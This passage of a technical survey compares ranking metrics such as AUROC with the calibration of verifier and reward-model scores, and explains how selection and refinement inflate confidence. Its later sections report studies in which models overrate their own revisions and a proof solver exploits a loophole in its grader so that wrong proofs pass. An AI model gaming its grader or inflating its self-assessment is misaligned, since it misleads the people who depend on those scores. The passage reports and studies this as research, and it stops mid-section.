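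The ability to rank questions by difficulty can reduce the number of answers a model needs to sample. Zhou and colleagues found that information about difficulty appears early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness is concentrated near the end. They used the early scores to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and the late scores to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 answers, and generated 17.6% as many tokens. Most of the reduction in tokens came from sampling fewer answers to questions with high early scores, which doesn't require the ability to tell one candidate answer from another.

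Because the two abilities are separate, a pooled AUROC can mislead about which of two methods is better. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling data of uneven difficulty can reverse how two methods rank on each part of the data. The paper compares parts of a dataset, but the same arithmetic applies to single questions.

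### Adding a constant to one question's scores

Suppose a verifier's scores for question q all rise by the same amount c_q. For any two candidates i and j,

(sᵢ + c_q) − (sⱼ + c_q) = sᵢ − sⱼ,

so their order and even the distance between them stay the same. Every question can have a different constant, and no within-question measure will change.

Suppose a verifier scores one right and one wrong answer to each of two questions. It gives 0.9 to the right answer to question A and 0.8 to the wrong one. For question B, the scores are 0.6 and 0.5. The verifier ranks the answers to each question correctly, but the wrong answer to A outscores the right answer to B. When the answers are pooled, one of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer is therefore in the wrong order. Adding 0.35 to both scores for B, or subtracting 0.35 from both scores for A, would put all four pairs in the right order.

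| Scores | A: right, wrong | B: right, wrong | Within-question AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.700 |
| B raised | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| A lowered | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

Accuracy is 50% in every row. Raising B improves pooled AUROC from 0.75 to a perfect 1.0 but increases overconfidence from 20 points to 37.5. Lowering A produces the same AUROC but reduces overconfidence to 2.5 points. Pooled AUROC reflects shifts in one question's scores relative to another's, but not whether overall confidence rose or fell.

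Unlike the general rise in confidence described earlier, a shift that varies by question can raise pooled AUROC, lower it or leave it alone.

### Why pairwise preferences leave the constant open

Some verifiers learn their scores in a way that never fixes these constants. Developers commonly train a *reward model*, a model that scores responses, on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ depend on the difference between their rewards:

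Pr(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, r the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the logistic function. Training adjusts r to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

Adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward r(x, y) leaves every preference probability unchanged, because c(x) appears in both answers' rewards and cancels. The training loss doesn't change either, so more comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine c(x).

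For example, suppose a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of −1. The model predicts that the right answer is preferred with probability σ(2), or about 0.88, where σ is the logistic function. Applying σ to each reward separately and treating the result as confidence gives 0.73 for the right answer and 0.27 for the wrong one. Adding 3 to both rewards leaves the predicted preference at 0.88 but raises the two confidences to 0.98 and 0.88.

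A trained reward model does assign some level to each prompt. That level depends on the model's starting weights, any extra penalty in training and how the network generalises from one prompt to another. It might follow difficulty, but the comparisons don't reward the model for this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) accordingly describes Bradley-Terry scores as meaningful only within one prompt. Preferences between responses to different prompts would fix the prompts' levels relative to one another, though the same constant could still be added to all of them.

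Labels that mark individual answers as right or wrong do constrain the level of a model's scores. If an answer is wrong, a Brier loss penalises a score of 0.88 more than a score of 0.27, whatever the other candidates scored. But the scores can still be off by different amounts on different groups of questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a model built by their own company, FuturixAI. They adjusted its probabilities to fit 1,024 labelled answers, then used them as a reward to train another model. On problems that the second model mostly failed before training, the reward averaged 0.28, but only 17% of that model's answers were correct.

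The reinforcement learning in that experiment subtracts the average reward for a problem's answers from each answer's reward, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one problem would have had no effect. Such a constant doesn't change the weighted vote of Taubenfeld and colleagues either. It becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a probability or compares it with a fixed threshold.

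### When every candidate is wrong

A question contributes to a within-question measure only if it has at least one correct and one wrong candidate. Otherwise |R_q⁺| · |R_q⁻| is zero, and there are no pairs to count. In the earlier example, a model wrote two candidates for each of 100 questions, with one right answer for 60 of them and none for the other 40. Its within-question AUROC is 1.0 because it orders the 60 pairs correctly. This AUROC would be the same whether the model scored the 80 wrong answers to the other 40 questions all at 0.95 or all at 0.05.

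Within-question AUROC requires questions with both correct and wrong answers, which can exclude most of a test. In the probe study by Xi and colleagues, only 1,019 of 4,000 questions had both from Qwen, and 1,012 had both from Ministral. The within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637 are therefore based on about a quarter of the questions. Zhou and colleagues could use 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question, even though each had 512 answers.

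Which questions drop out also depends on the number of samples. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, ten independent samples will all be wrong 60% of the time, and 30 samples 21% of the time. Two studies of the same model can therefore report within-question figures for different sets of questions. Pooled AUROC includes answers to the excluded questions by pairing them with answers to other questions, but this only shows whether their scores are low relative to those other answers.

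The excluded questions include some on which a model is confidently and consistently wrong. In a further experiment, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU with the options in four different orders, and sampled five answers for each order. On questions where the model's most common answer was the same wrong option in every order, it was right only 4% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 0.89, compared with 0.94 on questions where its most common answer was correct in every order. The probe's scores separated the two groups better, but still averaged 0.67 on the consistently wrong group.

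High scores on questions that every candidate got wrong don't by themselves prove that a verifier is miscalibrated. If 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct, the other 30% are wrong, and some of those will come from questions on which every candidate failed. The probe's ECE on this test was only 0.030, even though its average score on the consistently wrong questions was 0.67. Calibration has to be judged on these questions together with all the others that got similar scores.

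Majority voting doesn't solve this either, because four identical mistakes look like strong agreement. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues describe a verifier that reads two solutions together and gives calibrated confidence scores with written reasons. They report that it does especially well when both solutions are wrong in the same way, where majority voting fails. Ranking can't help in that case because neither solution should score higher than the other, so the verifier has to give both a low score.

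## What ranking evaluations miss and when it matters

Most common tests of verifiers and reward models check only the order of scores. Whether that is a problem depends on how people use the scores.

### Four tests of order

*Pairwise accuracy* is the simplest test. Each item has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and the accuracy is the share of items where the preferred response gets the higher score, r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻). Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores does not change the accuracy, even if each prompt has a different function.

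*Best-of-N accuracy* requires the preferred response to outscore all the alternatives. The reward-model benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) points out that this is stricter than pairwise accuracy, because a single ranking error fails the whole item. Like pairwise accuracy, though, it doesn't measure the level of the scores. A verifier passes if it gives the right answer 0.6 and three wrong ones 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and it also passes if the scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96.

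AUROC is pairwise accuracy with the pairs drawn from the whole test. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses this equivalence to check whether automated reviewers write more comments on weaker papers, pairing every paper in the weaker group with every paper in the stronger one. Because AUROC compares answers to different questions, the increasing function must now be the same for every question.

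The last test is accuracy at a fixed share kept, which is the fraction of correct answers among, say, the 80% with the highest scores. Phalod reports the error at 50% and 80%, and the area under the curve of error against share kept. He also reports the largest share of answers that can be kept with an error of at most 10%. This figure doesn't test a preset threshold, because the cutoff is chosen from the outcomes, so inflating the scores would only move the cutoff.

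| Test | What it counts | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Correctly ordered pairs of responses to one prompt | Any strictly increasing change, which may differ by prompt |
| Best-of-N accuracy | Prompts whose preferred response has the top score | The same, plus any reordering below the top |
| AUROC | Correctly ordered pairs of right and wrong answers across the test | Any strictly increasing change shared by all answers |
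| Accuracy at a fixed share kept | Correct answers among those with the highest scores | The same as AUROC, plus any reordering within the kept answers |

### What current benchmarks report

*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives a reward model one correct response and several wrong ones, and counts how often the correct one gets the highest score. One subset, for prompts with several correct answers, also scores the margins between rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards would change neither the ranking nor the margins. *RMGAP* tested 24 model configurations on pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and the stability of their rankings when the prompt is paraphrased.

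Some judges compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately. *Open Rubric System* (2026) evaluates its judge this way on the benchmarks JudgeBench and PPE. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a response wins only if the two verdicts agree; otherwise the result is a tie. These results contain no probabilities, so calibration can't be computed from them.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine language model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and note that the earlier GPT-4 report did cover calibration.

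A few papers on reward models measure calibration. *WildReward* (2026) turned its model's scores into probabilities with a two-parameter logistic curve, fitted on half of a benchmark's data. The ECE on the other half was below 3%. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models' calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy.

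Both papers measure whether a model's *preferences* are calibrated. Among pairs where the model gives one response an 80% chance of being better, that response should be better 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so this test can show that the differences are too large, but not that all the rewards are too high. A model can be well calibrated about which of two wrong responses is better and still score both at 0.95.

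*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a reason not to measure the level of rewards. If people only ever provide comparisons, a true numerical reward may have no meaning beyond the order those comparisons reveal. The paper therefore uses an error measure that ignores scale. It counts 1 when the learned and true rewards disagree about which response wins, and ½ when only one of them ties the two responses. The argument is plausible for preferences between writing styles but weaker for correctness, because anyone with an answer key can count how many of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

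Benchmark accuracy seems to predict how well a reward model chooses among samples. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger best-of-N gains on code and mathematics, although it sampled from only one language model. But in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results when used to train a language model. *RewardBench 2* concludes that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. It attributes the remaining differences to details of the training set-up, so these results don't show that calibration is the missing factor.

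### Which uses need probabilities

| Use | What it needs | Effect of inflating all scores in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the best of several candidates | Order within a question | None |
| Forming preference pairs for training | Order within a question | None |
| Keeping a fixed top share of all answers | Order across questions | None |
| Accepting every answer above a fixed score | Probabilities | More wrong answers get through |
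| Stopping a refinement loop | Probabilities | The loop stops too early |
| Abstaining below a stated confidence | Probabilities | The model abstains too rarely |
| Dividing computation between questions | Probabilities | Hard questions get too few samples |
| Telling a user how sure to be | Probabilities | The user trusts the answer too much |

The first group has exceptions. For example, a developer who forms preference pairs only when the scores differ by at least 0.2 is using the distances between scores as well as their order.

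In the 100-answer example, the calibrated verifier scored 50 answers 0.8 (40 correct) and 50 answers 0.2 (10 correct), and inflation raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.70. A rule with a fixed threshold, accepting any answer scored 0.7 or above, would accept 50 answers before inflation, 80% of them correct. After inflation, it would accept all 100, and only 50% would be correct. A rule that keeps the top-scoring half would accept the same 50 answers both times.

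The threshold of 0.7 might come from weighing gains against losses. If a correct accepted answer is worth 3 points and a wrong one costs 7, accepting an answer with probability p of being correct gains

3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7

on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. With the calibrated scores, the rule earns 40 × 3 − 10 × 7 = 50 points. With the inflated scores, it loses 200, so accepting nothing would have been better. The verifier's ranking is equally good in both cases.

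In a refinement loop with the same threshold, the calibrated verifier would send the 50 answers it scored 0.2 back for revision, while the inflated one would accept every first attempt, including the 40 wrong answers among those 50.

A system that divides computation between questions also needs accurate probabilities, because a correct ranking shows which questions need more samples but not how many more. If each sampled answer to a question is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a question with p = 0.2, it takes 14 samples to raise that chance to 95%. A system that estimates p as 0.7 would stop at three samples, which give a chance of only 49%.

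Researchers disagree about whether abstention needs calibration. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a confidence method for its ranking when setting abstention thresholds, and for its calibration when showing confidence to clinicians. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) treats calibration as important for deciding whether a model should answer or defer. Its example is a mathematics tutor that runs on a student's device and can pass questions to a teacher.

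Both can be right, because people set thresholds in different ways. A hospital that refers the least confident 20% of cases to a doctor needs only the order of the scores to be right. A hospital that picks its cutoff using its own labelled cases also needs only the order, at least until the scores shift. But if the tutor has to defer whenever it has less than an 80% chance of being right, the answers it scores at 0.8 have to be right about 80% of the time.

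### Rewards with a per-question baseline

Reinforcement learning falls between the two groups. In GRPO, a common method, the model samples several answers to a question, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the sampled answers. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

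Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to all of one question's scores but preserves the differences between them. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which cancels uniform scaling of the scores but not uneven scaling. The table shows three answers to one question, always in the same order.

| Verifier's scores | Advantage | Advantage after division |
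|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | +0.40, 0, −0.40 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.95, 0.55, 0.15 (constant added) | +0.40, 0, −0.40 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 (distances halved) | +0.20, 0, −0.20 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 (uneven inflation) | +0.21, +0.17, −0.38 | +0.78, +0.63, −1.41 |

In the last row, the middle answer has gone from neutral to strongly encouraged. If that answer is wrong, training now makes it more likely, even though the verifier's ranking hasn't changed.

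Dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify minor differences in reward, as *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) explains. Its developers used GRPO to train a judge that scores two responses and picks the better one. The judge earned 4 points for picking the right response and lost points when its scores were far from the target scores. In 78% of groups, all the sampled judgments picked the same response, so subtracting the average cancelled the reward for picking correctly. What remained was mostly small differences in how close the scores were to their targets. To avoid magnifying these differences, the developers left out the division, so the scale of the rewards still affected training.

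### Studies in which ranking and calibration diverge

Phalod also compared the calibration of P(True) and the option score. For Qwen-7B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, P(True) was much better at ranking, as described earlier, but its ECE was higher, at 0.239 against 0.166. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) had a higher AUROC, at 0.667 against 0.593, but also a higher ECE, at 0.351 against 0.123. A developer who used AUROC to choose between the scores on TruthfulQA would have picked the one with nearly three times the calibration error.

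The results don't always follow this pattern. Phalod tested five models on two datasets, and with his default prompt the ten comparisons between P(True) and the option score came out as follows:

- better ranking and worse calibration in four
- better ranking and better calibration in two
- worse ranking and better calibration in two
- worse ranking and worse calibration in two

Three of the ten differences in AUROC were small enough to be due to chance, but all four outcomes still occur among the other seven. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, for example, P(True) improved AUROC from 0.547 to 0.759 and reduced ECE from 0.134 to 0.064. Which score ranks better is therefore a poor guide to which is better calibrated.

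Fazla and colleagues compared eight ways of measuring confidence across 12 models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The methods use the model's output probabilities or how much its repeated answers differ, so none is self-verification. GPT-4.1-Mini answered 43.0% of the questions correctly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.64 across the methods, which was competitive with the other models but not high, and its ECE was above 39% with every method.

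Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4.1-Mini, had almost the same accuracy, 42.4%. When confidence was the probability of the chosen answer letter, Qwen2-VL-7B's AUROC was also close to GPT-4.1-Mini's (0.656 against 0.642), but its ECE was much lower (12.6% against 39.8%). Some of the ECE gap may come from how the study rescaled scores with no upper limit to a range of 0 to 1. The gap was smaller (26.9% against 42.6%) when confidence was the share of repeated answers that agree, which needs no rescaling.

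Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell by 12.3 points, and its ECE rose by 11.5 to 13.0 points depending on the method. ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell because the model's confidence barely changed.

In the same study, ranking and calibration often improved together when the questions were easier for the model. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did best on both measures for MRI scans, where it answered 69.3% correctly. It did worst on tissue slides and endoscopy images, where its accuracy was 32–34%.

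*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recounts a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues, who built models to predict acute kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals. They fitted the models to data from 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistic, as AUROC is known in this field, stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the patient population changed. The share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and later patients were older and took different medications. A hospital that monitored only the c-statistic would have seen little sign of a problem.

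The same article describes EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, its average prediction was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The signed calibration gap grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

A change of hospital can have the same effect as the passing of time. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from outside the group used to build it. The AUROC was close to 0.90, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 the model predicted. Only the patients changed in these medical cases, whereas self-training can change the model while the questions stay the same. A test of ranking misses any loss of calibration in both situations.

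### Which measure deserves priority

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC over ECE and the Brier score because they consider the scale of their confidence scores arbitrary. Models often state confidence on a distorted scale. Agreement between samples is coarse, and with two samples it can only be 50% or 100%. Penalising either score for its scale would obscure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. That is a good reason to use AUROC when comparing sources of information, especially if someone can correct the scale later.

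However, their best method depends on the scale of the stated confidences as well as their order. It averages a model's stated confidence with the agreement between its samples. With two samples per question, it had an AUROC of 84.2% on mathematics, compared with 71.3% for stated confidence from a single sample. If a model only states confidences between 0.9 and 1, differences in stated confidence can change the average by at most 0.05, while differences in agreement can change it by 0.25, so stated confidence only decides the order of answers with equal agreement. If the same confidences were spread between 0 and 1 in the same order, they could often outweigh agreement and change the combined ranking.

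Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report calibration next to its main result, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method. This would take little extra work, since measuring calibration requires only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer, and most benchmarks already have both. They also argue that research depends on confidence nobody has checked, for example when a model judges other models or generates or filters training data.

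That last argument is too broad. If a judge inflates all its scores equally, the win rates of the models it compares stay the same, and so does the top 10% of a filtered dataset. Uneven inflation can distort win rates, for example if the judge is more overconfident about one model's answers than another's. Inflation also affects filtering that uses a fixed threshold, because more items pass. The case for reporting calibration is strong for uses that depend on the scores' actual values.

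Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that ranking is a tighter limit than calibration. They simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of factual questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer about 380, 360 of them correctly, and withhold 390 correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and that share drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

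Yona and colleagues found that AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses come from a simulation and would differ with the distribution of scores, since two models with the same AUROC can make their mistakes at different levels of confidence. But recalibrating the simulated model would not recover the lost answers, because it was already well calibrated.

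They recommend replacing both ECE and AUROC with a curve that shows how many correct answers a model must discard to reach each error rate. The curve is more informative than a single AUROC, but like AUROC it depends only on how the answers are ranked. The calibrated and inflated verifiers in the 100-answer example would have identical curves, even though a threshold of 0.7 gives an error rate of 20% with the calibrated verifier and 50% with the inflated one. Marking where fixed thresholds such as 0.7 and 0.9 fall on the curve would reveal the difference.

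Their own remedy also depends on the actual confidence values. They want models to give doubtful answers in wording that matches their internal confidence, which would preserve the correct answers that abstention discards. But if that internal confidence is inflated, the wording will be too, and a user who hears "I'm fairly sure" will still be misled about how often such answers are right.

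## Overconfidence when answers are chosen or refined by score

A verifier can be well calibrated across all the answers a model writes and still be overconfident about the ones the model returns. When answers are kept because they scored high, a disproportionate number of them have scores that were too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choosing between projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, Vᵢ its estimate, and i* the option with the highest estimate. Then

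E[Vᵢ*] = E[maxᵢ Vᵢ] ≥ maxᵢ μᵢ ≥ E[μᵢ*].

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate is right on average. The second holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option chosen, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which option is chosen.

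Suppose three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment, since the chosen option is worth 0. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because errors change the choice less often. In a correction to their earlier paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment appear to shrink far too fast.

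| Separation between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

At a separation of 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing them. If true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimates have normal errors with variance σ², the adjusted estimate is

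m + (Vᵢ − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²),

assuming the true values are also normally distributed. This pulls every estimate towards the mean, and pulls harder when errors are large compared with the real differences. In the example with three equal options, τ² is zero, so all three estimates become m and the disappointment disappears. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), describes the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate m and τ² from the whole set of options.

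### A calibrated verifier that overstates its choices

An unbiased estimate is right on average among answers with the same true value, while a calibrated score is right on average among answers with the same score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would not make a calibrated verifier overconfident if each score took account of the question and all the other candidates' scores. But calibration is usually measured over a mix of questions, and a verifier can be calibrated over the mix without being calibrated on any single question.

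Take the questions from Taubenfeld and colleagues' thought experiment, half of them easy (95% of the model's answers are correct) and half hard (5%). This time the verifier gives 0.9 to 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and 0.1 to the rest. These rates are the same for easy and hard questions. With 1,000 answers to each kind, the counts are:

| Questions | Scored 0.9 | Scored 0.1 |
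|---|---|---|
| Easy | 855 correct, 5 wrong | 95 correct, 45 wrong |
| Hard | 45 correct, 95 wrong | 5 correct, 855 wrong |
| All | 900 correct, 100 wrong | 100 correct, 900 wrong |

Both scores are exactly calibrated over all 2,000 answers. The ranking is also good, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the easy questions, the hard questions and both combined.

Now suppose the model samples answers to each question until one is scored 0.9, then returns that answer. On the easy questions, 855 of every 860 such answers are correct, or 99.4%. On the hard questions, only 45 of every 140 are, or 32.1%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, 66% of the returned answers are correct, though all were scored 0.9.

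Selection changes the mix of questions behind the answers scored 0.9. Before selection, 86% of these answers came from easy questions, and their high accuracy made up for the many mistakes on hard ones. After selection, half come from hard questions. The overconfidence grows with the number of samples, as the next table shows for a model that returns an answer scored 0.9 if it has one and an answer scored 0.1 otherwise.

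| Samples per question | Mean score of returned answers | Accuracy | Signed calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 2 | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| 5 | 71% | 58% | 13 points |
| 10 | 81% | 62% | 19 points |
| 20 | 88% | 65% | 23 points |
| No limit | 90% | 66% | 24 points |

Selection is worth doing here because it improves accuracy by 16 points. However, each extra sample that raises accuracy also makes the scores of the returned answers less reliable as probabilities, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this.

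The Bayesian remedy also works in this example. A correct answer is nine times as likely as a wrong one to get a score of 0.9, so that score should multiply the odds of being correct by nine. On an easy question, the odds go from 19:1 to 171:1, a probability of 99.4%. On a hard one, they go from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of 32.1%. A verifier that reported these two probabilities would stay calibrated however many candidates the model sampled.

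To make this correction, the verifier has to identify which questions are hard. The other candidates' scores help, because 86% of answers to an easy question score 0.9, compared with 14% of answers to a hard one. If only two of 20 candidates score 0.9, the question is almost certainly hard, and the two high scores are much less reliable. A verifier that scores each candidate separately can't use this information. Real questions also don't divide neatly into easy and hard, so the correction would be less precise in practice.

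### Refinement and self-bias

A refinement loop also selects answers by score, since it ends as soon as the verifier accepts one. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, independently in each round. If the model can't solve a question, the chance of accepting a wrong answer rises from 10% in one round to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, over 20 rounds. Real rounds aren't independent, so the chance may be lower if the verifier rejects the same visible mistake every time, or higher if the model uses the criticism to remove only the flaws the verifier can detect.

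*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence of growing overconfidence. The paper defined a model's *self-bias* as the average score it gives its own outputs minus their average true score. If the true score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, self-bias is the signed calibration gap. Six models translated sentences, wrote texts containing given words, and solved mathematics problems. Each model criticised and revised its own output for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher.

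That rule pushes the scores upwards whether or not the outputs improve. For example, a Yoruba text said that mice that used to be diabetic no longer were, but GPT-4's first translation had rats developing diabetes. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated" without correcting the meaning. On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), a human gave the three versions −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and 0.

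To check their automatic measure of quality, Xu and colleagues had one graduate student score Yoruba translations from three models, with 50 per model from before refinement and 50 from after ten rounds. The scores did not measurably improve, but average self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Self-bias also grew when the outputs improved. In the word-list task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's texts contained every required word about 2% of the time at first and about 20% by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose much faster. Refinement made texts more fluent, which may have misled models that were supposed to judge something else. Larger models and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias. All six models are now old and the human check was small, so we can infer little from the size of these effects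 about current models, but the selection rule that helps produce them doesn't depend on the model.

### Scores that rise while accuracy stalls

Wu and Raghunathan found a similar divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which both wrote and checked the solutions in their main experiments. They used two groups of difficult mathematics problems. The model had solved those in the "hardest" group in none of 32 attempts and those in the "hard" group in fewer than 20% of attempts. For each of about 150 test problems per group, they ran 32 separate loops of up to 20 rounds. Without special training, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated.

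Problems this difficult should produce some overconfidence. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted only 10% of wrong answers, but two thirds of the answers it accepted on hard questions were wrong. Difficulty doesn't explain why the scores kept rising, because the problems were the same in every round. The solutions must have changed in ways that raised their scores without making them correct more often.

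Wu and Raghunathan then trained the verifier to find mistakes it had been missing. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution by itself can often find it when it also sees a correct reference solution, because it only has to compare the two. They used this as a source of training data, in three steps:

1. The model writes solutions to the training problems.
2. One copy of the model criticises each solution with the reference solution in view, and another copy criticises it without.
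3. Training makes the second copy's criticism and verdicts more like the first copy's, with an additional reward for correct verdicts.

After training, the verifier works without reference solutions, and its weights stay fixed during the loop.

Wu and Raghunathan compared verifiers on *coverage*, the share of solutions accepted by a given round, and *precision*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. At equal coverage, the trained verifier's precision was three to five times as high as the untrained one's. The trained verifier's precision also rose as the loop accepted more solutions, whereas extra rounds with the untrained verifier did not improve reliability.

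The paper describes the trained verifier as better calibrated, but precision at equal coverage, like accuracy when a fixed share of answers is kept, is mainly evidence of better ranking. The paper's plot of scores against accuracy over the rounds is more direct evidence about calibration.

The better verifier also led to more correct answers, most clearly on science problems, which they sorted by difficulty in the same way.

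| Qwen3-8B on science problems | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The 1.5% comes from a selection effect in the other direction. The model had failed these problems in every earlier attempt, but on some of them only through bad luck, so new attempts occasionally succeed.

On the hard mathematics problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Better verdicts account for only part of such gains. In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones and varied only the written criticism. On the hard group, the trained verifier's criticism still raised accuracy by 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's. Rewarding correct verdicts without teaching the verifier to find the flaw helped only slightly. The method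 needs trusted reference solutions, but only during training.

### Proofs that satisfy only their own grader

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *cognitive well* for a loop that settles on a wrong solution that both the solver and its grader judge essentially correct. Its main example is a proof-writing system by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, in which a model revises a proof over many rounds in response to a grader's criticism. On a test of 30 olympiad-style problems, the system's own grader gave full marks to its proofs for 28 of them in five independent checks. Most of these proofs were completely wrong, and expert graders put the system's accuracy at 24%.

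Repeating the check didn't help because the checks shared the same weakness. If a grader accepted 20% of wrong proofs at random, only about one wrong proof in 3,000 would be accepted five times in a row, which is why five identical grades looked like strong evidence. They added almost none, because averaging many checks removes random errors but not an error that every check makes.

Dang and colleagues suggest that revision itself causes the problem. The solver changes its proof in response to the grader's objections, so the final version has few flaws that the grader can detect. They also found that the solver had exploited a logical loophole in the grader's instructions, and that the grader had once passed a proof described in its own text as incomplete. Better instructions might therefore prevent some of these failures. When they ran the system once themselves, an automatic grader found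 only one such case, though it misses some errors that human graders catch.

One remedy is to check the doubtful steps separately from the proof. A model extracts the unproven statements that the proof depends on, and new instances of the model, without access to the proof, try to prove each statement and its negation. If one proves the negation, this shows the solver that its approach relies on a false claim. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without this stage it scored 34.3%, even though it could use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, the most the full system used on any problem. The difference is large, though 30 problems is a small test.

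Dang and colleagues also compared three graders on 1,000 proofs that humans had marked from 0 to 7. They counted a proof as accepted if it got at least 6. Marks were also grouped into four bands, and the last column shows how often each grader chose the same band as the humans.

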